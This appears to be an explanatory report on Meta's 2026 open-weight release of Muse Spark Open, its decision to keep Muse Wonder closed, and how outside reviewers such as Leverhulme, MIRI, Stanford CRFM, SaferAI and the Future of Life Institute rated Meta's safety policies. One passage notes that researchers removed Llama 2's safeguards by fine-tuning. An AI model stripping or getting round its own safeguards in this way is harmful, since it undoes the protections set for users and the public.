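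Meta kept the promise about nine weeks later, after releasing stronger models. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta had not decided whether to open it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October Meta announced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models". Muse Wonder is available through an API and Meta's coding product, Muse Code. Only Muse Code subscribers can use Muse Wonder Full.

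Three days after that, Meta published the promised weights under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Someone with that equipment can use it without a hosting company.

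Meta acknowledged that open weights bring risks of their own, so it gave the model additional safety training. It reported strong safeguards in the categories it measured and said the model met its own thresholds for release. Meta invited developers to fine-tune the model with its software but did not say in the announcement whether its testers had tried to remove the safeguards that way, as Gade and colleagues had done with Llama 2. Meta published a model card with detailed results alongside the weights, but the full evaluation report was still to come, so outside experts could read it only after the release had become irreversible.

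Muse Wonder remains closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, said that "because of both safety and capabilities" the company would generally not open its most powerful models. He said Meta would keep releasing good open models. He also said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American.

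### How far the stance was a principle

Meta's decisions fit the qualified position in its 2023 submission better than the idea that openness always makes AI safer. If outside scrutiny were the deciding factor, Meta would gain most from opening its strongest models, because an undetected fault in them could do the most damage. It did so with Llama 3.1 but not with Muse Wonder. By October 2026 Meta had moved close to the British officials' advice, offering its most advanced models through services it controls and opening a weaker one with extra safeguards.

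Safety is only one possible explanation for the change. Wang did not explain what he meant by "capabilities", which could refer to the danger of a powerful model or to the advantage of keeping it from competitors. While Meta trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it lost few sales by releasing models openly, and doing so attracted developers. In 2026 it began offering developers API access to its closed models, so the commercial reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 no longer applied in the same way. The public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

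Constantin also contrasts Wang's policy with a podcast interview about five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder, so the two positions conflict less if Zuckerberg meant models that companies keep entirely to themselves. But if his concern was control, they do conflict, because Meta can change, restrict or withdraw Muse Wonder at any time.

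European law may give Meta another reason to divide its models in this way. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act requires less documentation for free and open models unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful ones. Meta may not benefit, however. Muse Spark Open may be powerful enough to fall into that category, and regulators might not accept it as free and open because its licence lets many but not all developers use it for free.

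## How outside reviewers compared the companies' answers

Within days after the companies' answers appeared, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge University scored six of the companies in a published review. Meta came last with 48%, ten percentage points behind Amazon and 34 behind Anthropic. Two other readers who ranked the answers that week also put Meta last. Researchers who measured other things, such as how much a company discloses about its models, sometimes ranked Meta much higher.

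### The Leverhulme review

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared each company's answer with the 42 practices in the UK government's companion paper. A company received two points for a practice its answer met, one for a practice it might have met and none for a practice it did not meet, so the maximum was 84. The team of 15 included university researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI regulation and people who work on the security of language models. At least two members checked each score. The team did not score Inflection.

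| Company | Score | Where it did well | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Capability scaling: it was the only company to have published a policy. | Training data: it seems to have thought the question was only about users' data. |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Fairly strong throughout. Research teams must ask a dedicated data team before using data. | Capability scaling: its policy was still in preparation. |
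| Microsoft | 75% | Security | Capability scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. |
| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Capability scaling: its policy was unpublished. Its security answer was also slightly weaker than others'. |
| Amazon | 58% | Physical security of data centres | Model reporting: it did not mention model cards or commit to outside audits. |
| Meta | 48% | Research on risks | Security and misuse |

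The reviewers also gave letter grades. Anthropic received a B, the next three companies a C, Amazon an E and Meta an F, the grade for any score below 50%. Meta had about 40 points and needed 42 to reach 50%.

These percentages are shares of the points, although the reviewers wrote that no company met more than 82% of the practices. A practice that a company only might have met still earned one point, so Anthropic could have reached its 82%, about 69 points, by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices. Meta's 40 points could mean that it met 20 practices and failed the other 22, which would suggest large gaps in its policies. They could also mean that the reviewers were unsure about 40 practices, which would suggest mainly vague writing.

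Meta scored best in an area where points were easy to get. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers thought officials should word that practice more precisely. No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Meta cannot withdraw downloaded copies of Llama 2, but this put it at most one point behind any other company, because none received full marks.

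Three features of the method limit what the ranking can show. The reviewers treated the government's menu of practices as a standard to meet. They also weighted every practice equally, so a general statement about research could score as much as a commitment to pause training. Security and misuse, where Meta lost the most points, account for 14 of the 42 practices, or a third of the available points. The reviewers scored what companies wrote, so Meta could lose points for leaving its existing filters out of its answer on misuse.

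### How much open release affected Meta's score

Meta's defenders could call the comparison unfair because open release rules out some of the practices for addressing misuse. The reviewers put their spreadsheet online so readers could change the scores and see the effect. Readers can also make a rough estimate of the effect from the published totals.

The table shows Meta's highest possible score, and the lowest possible score for every other company, if the six misuse practices are removed. It assumes that Meta scored nothing on those practices, which would leave it with 40 points out of 72, or 56%, and that every other company got full marks on them. The table then repeats the exercise with the eight security practices removed as well. These figures were calculated from the rounded totals and do not appear in the review.

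| Company | Published score | Without misuse | Without misuse and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 79% | 73% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 71% | 63% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 71% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 69% | 61% |
| Amazon | 58% | 51% | 38% |
| Meta | 48% | 56% | 71% |

Excluding the misuse practices from the scores would let Meta overtake only Amazon, and only if Amazon had earned at least ten of the twelve points available for those practices. The four leading companies would stay well ahead. Open release may therefore have put Meta last by lowering its misuse score, but that effect is too small to explain how far Meta trailed the leaders.

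If security is also excluded, only Anthropic is certain to stay ahead of Meta. That result is much less useful, because it assumes Meta scored nothing on security, although Meta's answer described several measures. Releasing some models openly is also little reason to excuse a company from this area, since it still has unreleased models to protect, as Meta acknowledged.

### Rankings by Soares and Gray

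Nate Soares ranked the same six answers in MIRI's commentary, with help from Matthew Gray, who read them more closely. Soares put Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray mostly agreed, but considered OpenAI and Anthropic about equal and Amazon only modestly worse than Microsoft. Both saw a large gap between Amazon and Meta. Gray summed up Meta's position as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points."

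Soares and Gray agreed with the Leverhulme reviewers that Meta came last, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on the points system. The evidence is weaker than three separate studies would provide, because everyone read the same documents and Soares and Gray had seen the Leverhulme scores. Soares had only skimmed the answers. He also believed that publishing model weights already did more harm than good, so he was unlikely to rank Meta highly however well it wrote its answers.

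The reviewers disagreed most about OpenAI, which came fourth in the Leverhulme review and first or second for Soares and Gray. The Leverhulme reviewers checked whether each answer matched the government's list, and OpenAI lost points because its scaling policy was unfinished. Soares and Gray considered whether a company understood the dangers. Gray gave OpenAI credit for acknowledging that current ways of controlling AI would not work on systems much smarter than people, and for making a testable prediction about the problem. Soares would still have given all six companies an F by this standard.

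Adding up marks practice by practice can also hide how one decision affects several areas. If Meta releases a model's weights, that changes what it can do about theft, misuse and dangerous abilities discovered later. A points system records this as a few missing marks in different places, which good answers on research or watermarks can offset. Reading the answers together makes the connection clearer but relies more on the reader's judgement. Soares first ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind, then changed his mind after Gray argued that DeepMind had addressed catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, which Microsoft never mentioned.

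Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents alone. He found little to evaluate unless a company argued with the questions or wrote something plainly wrong. For example, two companies offered maximum rewards of $15,000 and $20,000 to people who find security flaws. Gray asked whether the difference mattered, or whether a company that gave no figure might be paying more. He recommended also looking at companies' records and other statements.

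### Other ratings of Meta

Several groups have rated AI companies using broader evidence. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measured how much developers disclosed about their leading models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) updated it in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept those commitments.

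The other two ratings cover how companies manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies that companies published after a second AI summit, in Seoul in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates both policies and conduct in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

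| Rating | Evidence from | What the raters scored | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CRFM | Up to September 2023 | Disclosure about one model per company, on 100 indicators | 1st of 10 (54 out of 100) |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to December 2024 | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments, on 30 indicators | Joint 5th of 16 (67%) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | Commitments in written safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | 4th of 12 (21%) |
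| Wan and colleagues | 2025 | Disclosure, on 100 revised indicators | 9th of 13 (31 out of 100) |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to June 2026 | Experts' grades in six areas, informed by 37 indicators | 4th of 9 (D+) |

#### Transparency about models

Llama 2 came first in the Stanford index in October 2023, the month Meta answered the UK government. Amazon's Titan Text came last with 12 points, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The research paper behind the ranking, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), breaks the scores down by subject. Llama 2 got full marks for basic facts about the model and for access to it, both of which are much easier to provide when anyone can download the weights. It tied with GPT-4 for the best scores on disclosing risks and the measures taken against them. It scored 40% on usage policy, compared with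 80% for GPT-4.

Meta could come first in the Stanford index and last in the Leverhulme review because open release helped it in one and hurt it in the other. The index gave developers points for publishing a fact, whether or not the fact was reassuring. British officials, by contrast, wanted to know how a company would control its models and what it would do about more dangerous ones.

Meta's transparency score rose to 60 in 2024 and then fell to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). Part of the fall reflects new indicators the researchers had added to make the test harder, but the average score fell by only 17 points while Meta's fell by 29. Among the six companies that the researchers scored in all three editions, Meta went from first to last.

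Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the 2025 score was for Llama 4, which Meta had also released openly, and that Meta prepared its own report for the researchers. The result therefore cannot be due to a closed model or a refusal to take part. Wan and colleagues found that companies with open models disclosed more on average, but with large differences between companies. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, whereas Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30.

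#### Promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues divided the eight American pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for proof in documents the companies had published. Meta and Amazon each satisfied 20. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft led, as in the Leverhulme review, but Meta trailed them by much less. Meta also scored well above the 53% average for all 16 companies, several of which build few large models of their own.

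Meta and ten other companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no public document they considered sufficient. One question covered programmes to detect insider threats, and another covered limits on access to weights. Meta had addressed both in its 2023 answer to the UK government, but the researchers either did not consider that answer or judged it insufficient.

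The researchers could also be generous, giving credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many questions were vague enough to cause disagreement, and the two people scoring each company initially agreed about 76% of the time.

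#### Written safety frameworks

Meta did better after it published the risk thresholds missing from its 2023 answer. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored 21% and ranked fourth, one point ahead of Google DeepMind and behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The median score was 18%, so a high rank did not mean a strong framework.

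Meta's threat scenarios earned it the highest score of any company, 41%, for modelling how an AI system might lead to a catastrophe. Its lowest score was 15%, for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The researchers also marked companies down for wording such as "may consider", and found more of it in Google DeepMind's framework than in Meta's.

Stelling and colleagues' scores depend on whether a commitment exists, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is set too high to be useful. This matters for Meta, whose 2025 condition for stopping development was hard to meet. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' wider practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say their results differ from such scores because their study focuses more narrowly on written commitments.

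#### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, although not every expert graded every area. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because its grade improved from D to D+ and partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies, and the new one added Mistral, which came last.

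Meta scored 1.32 on the index's four-point scale, well behind Google DeepMind, which came third with 2.01. Meta's best grade was a C- for its safety framework, which now gave more detail about how the company identifies risks. The institute also noted that Meta pays outsiders for reporting flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta and five other companies received an F for their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

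The index includes evidence about companies' conduct that was not in their 2023 answers. For example, the institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but wrote that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. It also listed Meta among the companies that had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally. But the institute could not assess how well companies protect model weights, because they disclose so little about it. Security made up almost a fifth of the points in the Leverhulme review, so a company that did badly on security in 2023 would lose less in this index.

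Some of the index's indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. They include whether a company answered the institute's survey, which Meta did, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. A reader who rejects that call has reason to discount part of the grade.

The rating projects share people and material. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both the 2025 transparency index and the White House study. SaferAI supplied the criteria and some of the evidence for the framework grades in the AI Safety Index. Zach Stein-Perlman co-wrote the Leverhulme review and created AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. Agreement among these ratings about Meta is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.
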